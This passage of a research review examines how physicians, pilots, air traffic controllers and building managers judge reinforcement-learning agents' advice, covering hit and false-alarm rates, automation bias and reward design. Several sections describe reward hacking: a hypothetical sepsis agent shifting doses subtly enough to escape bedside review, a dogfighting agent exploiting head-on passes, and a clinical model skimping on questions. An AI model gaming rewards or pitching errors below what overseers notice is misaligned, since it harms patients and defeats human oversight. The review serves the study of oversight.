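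The checklist method would require more from domain experts, because users type rules in a database language. An engineer could type the rules for them, much as in trajectory inspection, where clinicians suggested what to check and a program did the counting.

Both approaches need an agent whose predictions people can read, but some agents plan with strings of numbers that have no agreed meaning, and others output an action without predicting anything. Medicine also has few rules as strict as those of Tug of War. Even the rule that patients don't leave intensive care on vasopressors had apparent exceptions in the sepsis records. A doctor's rule would therefore usually be of the "hardly ever" kind, and somebody would have to read the cases that broke it to find out which were mistakes.

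## Physicians deciding whether to stop an unsafe recommendation

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians at Imperial College London to find out whether doctors would stop a dangerous dose at the bedside (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Three of the researchers had helped develop the AI Clinician. Unlike most of the experiments with games, theirs mixed acceptable recommendations with bad ones, so it gives both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

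### A ward round with six simulated patients

Each physician walked into a mock intensive care room that had a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. The physician assessed a patient with sepsis, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline (a common vasopressor) for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.

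A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses and four explanations. The physician could change the prescription and the request for help. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They asked separately whether the physician agreed with the recommendation, because a doctor can prefer another dose without thinking the recommended one is dangerous.

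Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The first one each physician saw was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had done well on past records but nobody had yet tested it prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive.

There was no AI, and the researchers wrote every recommendation. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. For example, one unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues reported in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

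### What the physicians stopped

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). They would have let about 13 extreme doses go ahead, but asked for a senior opinion in roughly half of those cases. If those requests count as stops, the physicians stopped 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, which isn't a fair comparison because only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians wanted a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations. Festor and colleagues don't report how many of these the physicians also stopped, so the share of safe recommendations that physicians stopped or escalated could be from 36% to 65%.

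Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't quite average to the overall 83%. Juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. Much of the protection for juniors would therefore come from a colleague who wasn't present, so the experiment couldn't show whether that colleague would have caught the error.

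After one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Nearly everyone held firm, but two juniors who had stopped the dose gave in and allowed it. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but colleagues on a real ward also have opinions about the AI and could sway a physician in the same way.

About a fifth of the participants had some experience with AI research, so not all of them were strictly domain experts without machine-learning training. The researchers found no sign that this experience affected the results, although a fairly large effect could go undetected in a group of eight.

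### The same physicians on a ward where errors are rare

The two rates give a sensitivity of

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) ≈ 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5

A d′ of 1.5 means that these physicians, if shown one safe and one unsafe recommendation side by side, would pick out the unsafe one about 86% of the time. The 95% intervals around the two rates are consistent with a d′ from about 1.0 to 2.1. The response threshold, c, is −0.2, so the physicians were slightly inclined to stop recommendations. A d′ of 1.5 is modest for errors this extreme, mainly because the physicians stopped so many safe doses.

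One in three recommendations was unsafe in the experiment. The share of stops that were correct was therefore

(⅓ × 0.83) ÷ (⅓ × 0.83 + ⅔ × 0.29) ≈ 59%

Suppose that only one recommendation in a hundred is unsafe. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the physicians would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and about 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only 3% of their stops would be correct.

Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what happens after a stop. If the doctor simply sets the dose herself, as she does today, then 35 needless stops for each dangerous dose might be acceptable, though they would cancel much of the benefit of having an agent. But after weeks of needless stops, doctors would probably demand stronger evidence before intervening. If they became so cautious that half of their stops were correct, with the same d′ of 1.5, they would catch only about one unsafe dose in 40. The bell curves are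 unreliable that far out, but even a rough version of this trade-off would be a serious problem.

### When stopping a "safe" dose is reasonable

Some of the 29% may not be mistakes, because the physicians disagreed widely about the same patients before they had seen any advice. Among the 19 whose eye movements Nagendran and colleagues could record, prescriptions differed from the group's average for that patient by an average of 217 ml per hour for fluid and 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressor. A physician who wants to limit fluid because the patient has a weak heart may sensibly stop a dose that a colleague would have prescribed.

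The experiment would have been more informative if it had also shown physicians some of their colleagues' prescriptions, labelled as AI advice. If the physicians had stopped about 29% of those too, the false-alarm rate would mostly measure disagreement between doctors rather than their ability to judge an agent.

The unsafe recommendations were extreme compared with the normal spread between doctors. After seeing one, the 19 physicians settled on a vasopressor dose that differed from it by 0.30 micrograms on average, about seven times the typical distance between one physician and the group.

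An agent that had learned to hack a blood-pressure reward could recommend doses well within that spread. If it added 0.03 micrograms of vasopressor to every patient's dose, each dose would look like one a colleague might order, and the error would be visible only across many patients. Physicians in the simulation made a single decision about each of six unrelated patients, so it tests whether they notice gross errors presented as an agent's advice, not whether they can detect reward hacking.

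### Rejecting advice and still moving towards it

Physicians changed their prescription after 46% of the recommendations. The average change in fluid was 80 ml per hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice, which Festor and colleagues take as a sign that unsafe advice had less influence. The average change in vasopressor, however, was 0.01 micrograms after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice.

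They also used a measure that takes into account how far away the advice was:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

The measure of how far physicians moved towards the advice, which is 0 if they ignored it and 1 if they adopted it completely, didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The vasopressor averages are consistent with this. After safe advice, physicians changed their dose by 0.01 and ended up 0.04 away from the recommended dose, so they covered about a fifth of the distance. After unsafe advice, they changed it by 0.08 and ended up 0.30 away, again covering about a fifth of the distance. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from 38 physicians with averages from 19 of them and assumes that they moved towards the advice.

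Physicians may have given extreme advice about as much weight as sensible advice, so that extreme advice moved their doses more because it was further from the doses they had in mind. A physician could then stop an unsafe recommendation and still prescribe more vasopressor than she would have without seeing it. The physicians who moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would limit the harm if a senior colleague were available.

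### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked properly for 19 of the 38. The eye-tracking results come from the same people and sessions as the study's other results, so they are not an independent replication. These 19 physicians were also less experienced, with 32% seniors compared with 55% in the full group.

The glasses recorded fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues see no sign that physicians were trying to work out what had gone wrong. But the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose. Someone who has decided on a low dose of vasopressor doesn't need to reread the chart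 to reject a very high one.

The four explanations were a sentence about how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, a predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important patient readings, and the three past cases that had influenced the AI most. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to detect such a difference, so the result doesn't show that physicians ignored the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

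A bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about explanations from this experiment is that, for each patient, the researchers showed the same four explanations with both the safe and the unsafe dose, to avoid adding more conditions. Nothing in the explanations was specific to the unsafe dose, so even a physician who studied them carefully could not have used them to spot the error, though they may still have been reassuring.

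The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but gave the past cases only 1.4. Their ratings of each explanation didn't match how much they had looked at it, which is a reason to be careful with ratings. Fixations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a text about three past patients takes longer to read than a chart of five bars, whichever is more useful.

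### Whether an explanation changes the prescription

An earlier experiment used the AI Clinician's real recommendations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023) showed 86 intensive care doctors the records of past patients on a computer. For each patient, the doctors chose doses for the next hour after seeing one of four things: the record alone, the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the agent's doses, or the agent's doses with an explanation.

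| Shown with the record | Average difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The agent's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The agent's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The table compares doctors who saw the extra information with doctors who saw only the same patient's record. The differences were statistically significant for the agent's doses but not for other doctors' doses. The measure ignores direction, so the two groups would differ somewhat by chance even if the information had no effect. The agent's true influence on fluid is therefore probably smaller than 90 ml.

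Adding the explanation made no noticeable difference. The agent sorts patients into 750 groups, and the explanation listed the five readings on which the patient was closest to their group's average. A doctor could see from this why the agent put the patient in that group, but not why it recommended that dose for the group. Several doctors said the listed readings made no physiological sense. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the agent more closely.

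Nagendran and colleagues had no standard for which doses were right, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors' prescriptions got better or worse. It suggests that an agent won't necessarily make treatment more uniform. Doctors' doses became more varied when the agent recommended more of a drug than they would normally give, and more alike when it recommended less.

### Clinicians who accept half of a recommendation

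Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how clinicians use such advice by asking 24 of them to think aloud as they made treatment decisions. All worked in intensive care at a large American academic hospital system, and 15 were attending physicians, the most senior grade. The researchers retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most doctors had done. For each patient, participants decided whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged each of the two treatments. They saw the AI's advice for every patient except the first.

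They made the same choice as the agent about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, and 33% of the time when they didn't. With so few decisions, that could be chance. The recordings are more informative:

- Seven participants ignored the advice in all three decisions.
- Twelve negotiated, taking parts of it and changing others.
- Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it.
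- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

One of the negotiators thought the vasopressor advice was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. An experiment that offers only "stop" and "accept" cannot record this answer. The groups did not correspond to seniority, and the two participants who always accepted something were both attending physicians.

The clinicians also noticed real oddities in the agent. Its middle fluid level was 75 ml over four hours, which one of them compared to "sprinkling water on her". Another, whose patient didn't have low blood pressure, asked "why in the world is the AI asking me to start pressors". That recommendation closely resembles what Ji and colleagues found in the heart-surgery patient's chart. The clinician noticed the problem within minutes, but the comment led only to a general loss of faith in the system. Others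 objected to early vasopressors because guidelines put fluids first, although some evidence supports giving them early. A clinician with a single case can't tell whether an unusual recommendation is a known weakness of the agent or a defensible change in practice.

Participants found the agent more useful when it came with an explanation, but they didn't follow it more often. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, from least to most information, so some of the improvement in ratings may have come from getting used to the system. Sivaraman and colleagues also noticed that participants tended to bring the same level of trust or scepticism to every case, which is a poor way to oversee an agent that is reliable only for some kinds of patients.

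### Advice that is wrong in ordinary ways

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians with an AI system's real mistakes rather than planted overdoses. The system learned from hospital records, but not by reinforcement learning. It finds the 100 past situations most similar to the patient's, compares the death rates after each treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. On past records, its advice had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall, but not for patients who had many abnormal readings or whose plausible treatments differed widely.

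The researchers built written cases from six such patients. Five experienced specialists, who hadn't seen the system's advice, rated every possible treatment, and the treatments with the top rating counted as optimal. Each physician decided on four to six of the cases, one without advice and the rest with advice in one of three forms.

| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
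|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three treatments to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had always obeyed it, as Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise. But they would have scored about 47% if they had ignored it completely, and the improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). It is therefore safer to conclude only that weak advice did no measurable harm to the average decision.

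The physicians' choices are less encouraging about whether they could recognise weak advice. They picked the system's exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Physicians who were shown treatments to avoid also turned away from some good treatments because the system had wrongly warned against them.

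Adjusting the advice seems to have protected physicians in the single-recommendation group. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan, and in these six cases the neighbouring treatments were frequently optimal. Adjusting would help much less with the extreme doses in the Imperial College simulation, where a compromise could still be an overdose.

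The physicians also disagreed with each other as much as those in London had. Without advice, they chose as a group an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 available.

### Studies closer to the bedside

None of these decisions affected a patient. A more recent agent, trained by reinforcement learning to set insulin doses after heart surgery, has also been tested only on past records. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked two senior intensive care doctors to rate doses for 20 past patients without knowing which came from the agent and which from eight clinicians. The doctors rated the agent's doses at least as highly as the clinicians' for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

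Hiding the source of each dosing plan is a strength, because it keeps loyalty to colleagues and awe of the machine from influencing the ratings. But none of the plans was deliberately bad, so it's unclear how reliably the two raters would have marked down one that was. The ratings also depend on what experienced doctors consider sensible, so they are more useful for finding clumsy doses than for recognising an unfamiliar improvement.

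AI insulin dosing has been tested in randomised trials, partly because glucose readings show within hours whether a dose worked. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) compared an AI system with senior physicians in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes and found that the system's glucose control was no worse. Patients treated with its help spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, against 73.6% for the physicians' patients, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026). That review describes the system as using machine learning but doesn't specify reinforcement learning. Good average glucose control also doesn't show that doctors catch the system's bad doses, since a system can do well on average because it rarely makes them.

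*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, still calls for prospective safety studies before AI models guide sepsis treatment. The AI Clinician's developers have planned two steps towards this. In one, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, the agent runs in "shadow mode" on patient data from two British hospital trusts. Off-duty doctors review its advice, which the doctors on duty don't see. This is safe for patients, but it can't show how doctors would respond to the advice during a shift.

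Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* would put the agent on computers beside real patients in four intensive care units, with an estimated 64 participants. Only senior doctors would use it. The study would exclude patients whom doctors don't expect to survive the day or who aren't receiving full treatment, and therefore some of the cases where maximising survival is the wrong goal. It is meant to test whether the agent can run in real time, before a larger randomised trial measures whether patients do better. In early 2026, the trial registry still listed XP2 as not yet enrolling.

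## Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators judging learned controllers

The AI Clinician has yet to treat a patient, but a learned controller beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator in 2020, and by 2022 another had run the cooling plants of two real facilities. Professionals advised both projects, but neither project's paper reports how many faults they caught or missed. By contrast, researchers have run careful experiments on which advice air traffic controllers accept, but much of that advice came from people rather than an agent.

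### What the dogfighting agents earned points for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could fly an F-16 in simulated close combat, and to build trust in it. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the Lockheed Martin agent that finished second. The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose:

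damage per second = (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

Here d is the distance in feet. The environment rewarded an agent only for the damage it dealt. A fight ended after five minutes, or earlier if one aircraft ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet.

The damage formula doesn't include the direction of the attack. If two jets fly straight at each other at 400 knots each, they close at about 1,350 feet per second and cross the damage zone in under two seconds. An agent that keeps its nose on the target all the way in does about 0.9 units of damage, as much as it would do by staying 1,500 feet behind the opponent for a second and a half. Getting behind a good pilot can take a lot of manoeuvring, so the head-on pass can be an easier way to do the same damage. At 500 feet, where the damage stops, the aircraft are less than four-tenths of a second from a collision, but neither the damage formula nor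 the rules for ending a fight include collisions.

An untrained agent rarely hits anything, so the Lockheed team added other rewards. One of the agent's three basic policies earned points for getting into the "control zone" behind the opponent, and fighter pilots helped design the formula for this reward. The other two earned points for aiming at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack head-on. Only the control-zone policy lost points for getting too close, and only when it was behind the opponent and might overshoot. Another network chose among the three policies ten times a second.

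In the final event the agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. It took aggressive shots from head-on and the side, and it exploited the pilot's mistakes. The head-on passes helped to win the competition, which was the aim of the training, but a pilot who flew them in an exercise would risk two aircraft and two lives. If DARPA wanted tactics that a human could fly alongside, the passes were reward hacking. There may also have been some model exploitation, because the simulator supplied the opponent's exact position and speed, and aim that precise may not be possible with real sensors.

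During development, two people with military experience, a former pilot and an Air Force officer, watched a few playbacks of the basic policies and could object to what they saw. The team kept adjusting the reward functions until it was satisfied. Pope and colleagues don't list what the two viewers spotted, so this anecdote can't show how well expert review works.

Engineers discovered another fault that viewers could hardly have diagnosed from a playback, because to a pilot it would have looked as if a good agent had flown badly that day. The same network with the same inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The outputs differed at around the sixth decimal place, but at 50 decisions a second the differences grew, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals.

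DARPA's wider programme, Air Combat Evolution, culminated in live flights with a full-size aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. A pilot on board has to supervise the agent rather than fight it, and the 5–0 result doesn't measure how well a pilot can do that. A useful flight record would show how often the pilot took over when the agent was misbehaving and how often the pilot did so when it was flying acceptably. A flight without takeovers could mean that the agent was safe or that the pilot trusted it too much.

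### What it proves when pilots recognise a tactic

In Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, the pilots' verdict was favourable. The paper summarises a doctoral thesis on simulated combat between two pairs of F-16s that are too far apart to see each other. The agent controls only the engagement itself, while hand-written rules still handle tasks such as avoiding collisions and returning to base. For one aircraft and one enemy, the main part of the reward is

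reward = (angle by which the enemy's nose misses us − angle by which our nose misses the enemy) ÷ 180

averaged over all four pairings. It is 1 when the agent's aircraft points straight at an enemy that is flying directly away. In a head-on approach it is 0, so this agent has no reason to seek the passes that the dogfighting agent liked. A second term rewards a speed advantage over the nearest enemy, provided that the angle is already favourable.

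Fighter pilots from the Brazilian Air Force watched recorded episodes of two aircraft flown by learned agents and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and adaptive targeting from their own training. The researchers had not programmed the aircraft to cooperate, but they had chosen to reward them as a team after informal tests in which agents rewarded individually pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered.

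The pilots' verdict makes some clumsy failures unlikely but establishes little else. Dantas and colleagues say that the reward encodes what pilots call collective situational awareness, so an agent that scores well will tend to look familiar to pilots. The pilots also saw episodes from only the best-performing of the four training algorithms. They might also have found coordinated manoeuvres in the failed agents' flights.

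Tactics that look familiar to pilots can also depend on a weak opponent. The enemy aircraft followed fixed rules, and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have adapted to a predictable adversary. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent had adapted in this way, and its makers didn't discover this by watching it play. Pilots who see the same scripted enemy in every recording have little chance of noticing that an agent relies on the script.

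The review is a qualitative judgement, and the paper doesn't give the number of pilots or episodes. A better test would mix unlabelled episodes from this agent, from the agents that left the formation uncovered and from human pilots, and ask the reviewers which they would reject. Researchers can also use pilots' comparisons of flights to learn a reward function.

### Air traffic controllers who rejected their own solutions

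In the Imperial College simulation, physicians stopped 29% of the safe doses, and it was unclear how much of this was ordinary disagreement between doctors. An experiment with air traffic controllers comes closer to separating ordinary disagreement from other causes. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), which draws on joint work with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, reports how 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland responded to their own earlier decisions. The controllers had an average of two and a half years of experience, and three were still finishing their training.

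The controllers first solved a series of conflicts by hand. Each two-minute scenario included two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, and the controller could change their headings or speeds. About three weeks later, the controllers saw the same conflicts with an "automated" aid that proposed a solution, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

The aid's proposals came from people, not an algorithm. Half were the controller's own solutions from the first session, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised anything.

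| | Proposals rejected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 25% (64 of 256) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 43% (111 of 256) | 5.9 seconds |
| All proposals in busy traffic | 25% | 5.1 seconds |
| All proposals in quiet traffic | 43% | 5.7 seconds |

(The total of 512 is twice what 16 controllers and 16 scenarios would give, perhaps because everyone met each scenario under both of the aid's two settings.)

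Every proposal solved the conflict. If the overseer's job is to stop unsafe advice, all of these rejections are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is 25% even when the advice matches what the same person did three weeks before. For a colleague's solutions it is 43%. The experiment has no hit rate because none of the proposals was bad. But suppose that one proposal in a hundred were dangerous and that controllers stopped every one of those. The share of correct rejections would still be only

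0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 4%

or about 2% at the rate for colleagues' solutions. The second figure is probably the better guide to a learned agent, which has no reason to share a particular controller's habits.

But a rejection meant less here than for the physicians. The researchers had told the controllers that the aid would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Rejecting a proposal took a few seconds, whereas the physicians could disagree with a dose without stopping it. The controllers' 25% rejection rate must therefore include some proposals they rejected only because they preferred another solution, without suspecting that anything was wrong.

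Air traffic controllers rejected proposals less often in busy traffic, and Westin suggests that time pressure cut their evaluation short. If so, they would presumably have accepted more bad proposals as well. But the busy and quiet scenarios contained different conflicts, so the proposals in the busy ones may have been better.

### Inconsistency or dislike of machines

Controllers might reject their own solutions because they solve the same conflict differently each time, or because they dislike taking advice from a machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*).

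Each of the 14 controllers solved one conflict four times. Their consistency depended on what counted as the same solution. Ten repeated themselves every time by at least one of the researchers' four definitions. Most were consistent about whether the aircraft they moved passed behind or in front of the other one, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller could therefore have a stable style and still reject her earlier solution because today she would move the other aircraft. The researchers also mention that some of the "own" solutions in the Shannon experiment were averages of a controller's repeated attempts, and the controller may never choose the average of two good solutions.

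To test for a dislike of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a human colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, which left almost no difference to compare. Two participants reported accepting proposals they disagreed with, and one wrote that there was "no reason to distrust them". The controllers' false-alarm rate was only 5%, but this attitude could easily let a dangerous proposal through, which would be automation bias.

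The trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that matched a colleague's, a difference too small to count as a replication. Inconsistency remains the more likely explanation for the 25%, but neither study rules out the other explanation. The researchers discovered that controllers had rejected their own work only by checking the recordings, since the controllers believed they were judging a machine.

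### Personal and explained advice in MAHALO

MAHALO, a later European project, used reinforcement learning for some of its advice to controllers. Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it with 34 experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). One set of proposals followed each controller's own habits. Another came from a network trained on the whole group's decisions. For the third, "optimised" set, a reinforcement learning agent adjusted how early a conventional program would act and how far apart it would keep the aircraft, aiming to avoid conflicts and keep detours short.

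The researchers didn't have enough data to train a separate network for each controller, so they built the personal proposals by hand from patterns in six repeated solutions. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved, in which direction or by how much.

The controllers' ratings of how much they agreed with the proposals didn't favour personal advice consistently:

| Site and conflict | Agreement ratings |
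|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised higher than personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised higher than group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group higher than optimised |

In one condition in Italy, controllers rated the optimised proposals as closer than the personal ones to what they would have done. Westin and colleagues think the planned distance between the aircraft explains part of the pattern. In the optimised advice, this distance was about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, while the required minimum in this kind of airspace is 5. Controllers who normally left a similar distance tended to respond better to the advice. In the second Swedish conflict, controllers who changed the optimised proposals mostly reduced the distance. They were correcting excessive caution,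 since the experiment contained no deliberately unsafe proposals.

The proposals appeared as a line showing the new heading, as that line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or as both with text giving the planned distance. The extra information had no overall effect on acceptance, and if anything the responses got slightly worse. A controller who sees a planned distance of 10 miles can compare it with the 7 she would have chosen, and object. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people make an informed decision, which won't always increase agreement.

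That is sensible, but an experiment without bad advice can't show whether the explanations made controllers better at recognising it. The comparisons by preferred distance also used many statistical tests on groups of only seven to nine people, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

The controllers were open to using the system but less keen on accepting every proposal without inspecting it first, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes testing agents under a regulated assessment framework. A standard fixed in advance would give controllers a firmer basis for judging an agent than their own habits.

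### What building managers could not list in advance

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had an agent run the real equipment that chills water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

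Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, alternated daily between the agent and Trane's hand-written rules for three months at each site. The agent used about 9% less energy than the rules on the campus and 13% less in the other building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this as two live field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The savings figures come from a direct comparison, but Luo and colleagues' account of the building managers is a field report by the agent's developers.

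An agent rewarded only for saving energy could switch everything off, so the developers worked with the managers and Trane to write 59 limits on the settings and 24 on measurements such as temperatures. At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings within the 59 limits. It then discarded those that its model predicted would break the measurement limits, and usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

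The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable. Listing every unacceptable situation in advance, in a form that a program could use, was much harder, and they had never had to do it before. The developers also found it very hard to get them to quantify how bad a small violation would be. To make the agent's goal easier to understand, the developers had it minimise energy use over a fixed period instead of using a discount factor.

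Some of the limits turned out to be too strict. Suppose one rule requires the water to leave the chiller at 44°F or less, and another allows the setting to change by at most one degree at a time. If the setting is now 46°F, no new setting satisfies both rules. The real conflicts were more complicated, and engineers found them when the program had no permitted action left.

Engineers found other unnecessary limits by comparing the agent's decisions with those of the old rules, which had sometimes led to actions that the agent would have chosen but wasn't allowed to take. A manager walking around the building would probably not have noticed them, because the rooms were comfortable and only the energy bill was higher. Trane and the managers then helped decide which limits to relax.

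### A model that ignored its own settings

The most serious fault that Luo and colleagues describe was in the agent's model of the plant, which should have predicted the effect of each possible setting. The old rules had kept many settings the same throughout the historical data, so the model could predict energy use well from conditions in the building and outside, and it learned to ignore the settings. Its accuracy looked fine by the usual measure, but it predicted the same energy use for every setting, which gave the agent no basis for choosing between them.

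To detect this, the engineers turned the cooling experts' knowledge into tests. The experts knew that running too many chillers wastes energy when a building needs little cooling. The records confirmed it: at a low load two chillers used more energy than one, while at four times that load they used less. The engineers took a recorded moment with two chillers, changed the number to one, and checked whether the prediction moved as it should. In early versions it didn't move at all. They wrote tests for a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one score:

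test error = average of (|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of the change)

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new version of the model. To improve it, the engineers gave the model fewer inputs and trained it only on data from the agent's own decisions, which were more varied, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. As in the sepsis review by Ji and colleagues, engineers were needed to test whether the model matched what domain experts knew should be true.

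Dealing with faulty sensors also required both kinds of knowledge. The team found sensors stuck at one value, physically implausible readings, and measurements in different units from their limits. A checklist from the first site made the search at the second much quicker. The team found some problems only after close monitoring, or after the building's control system had taken control from the agent.

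The agent sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, to make colder water for the chillers. This used more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers. An operator who looked only at the towers could have mistaken this for waste and stopped it.

### Operators of power grids and railways

AI4REALNET, a European project, is developing assistants for people who manage power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's February slides list several reinforcement learning agents for power grids and an interface that connects them to the operator (AI4REALNET, 2026). CORDIS reports that the project has demonstrated its framework on simulated networks in all three fields, and describes this as evidence that the framework is adaptable.

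Such demonstrations come at an earlier stage than the experiments with air traffic controllers. They can show that a recommendation appears on the operator's screen with the information needed to judge it, but not that the operator would reject a harmful one. Researchers should be able to test this easily on the simulated networks. They could show grid operators their own earlier decisions, their colleagues' decisions and an agent's harmful decisions, all labelled as machine advice, and compare how often the operators reject each kind.

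## Reward functions written with experts

Before the cooling agent could run real equipment, building managers had to tell its developers what it must never do. Experts who help write a reward function have a harder job, because they must also say which outcomes are good, how good each one is, and how much of one is worth giving up for another. They usually explain this in words, which an engineer or, more recently, a language model turns into numbers.

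### What goes into the formula

Many hand-written reward functions add up the same few kinds of terms:

reward = outcome + w × progress − c × hazard

The outcome is what people ultimately care about, such as survival. The original AI Clinician's reward function had only this term. Progress is an intermediate signal, such as blood pressure in the target range, that gives the agent feedback long before the outcome. Hazard is 1 when the agent does something that experts consider dangerous and 0 otherwise. The weights w and c set how much the terms count relative to one another.

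With a hard limit, the program removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, as the cooling agent's program did, so the agent cannot break the limit to earn more points.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, condense the standard textbook advice into "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". But the outcome of a long hospital stay reveals little about which doses mattered, and an agent can achieve good average results by bad methods. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model to question simulated patients and then choose what to do. When they rewarded only the final choice, minus a penalty for each question, the average score often rose while the model learned to ask very few questions and failed in rare emergencies. Extra points for informative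 questions helped in a diagnosis task, although the test set had only two high-risk cases. In a dosing task, too many such points made the model ask too many questions.

### A weight that keeps a patient in hospital

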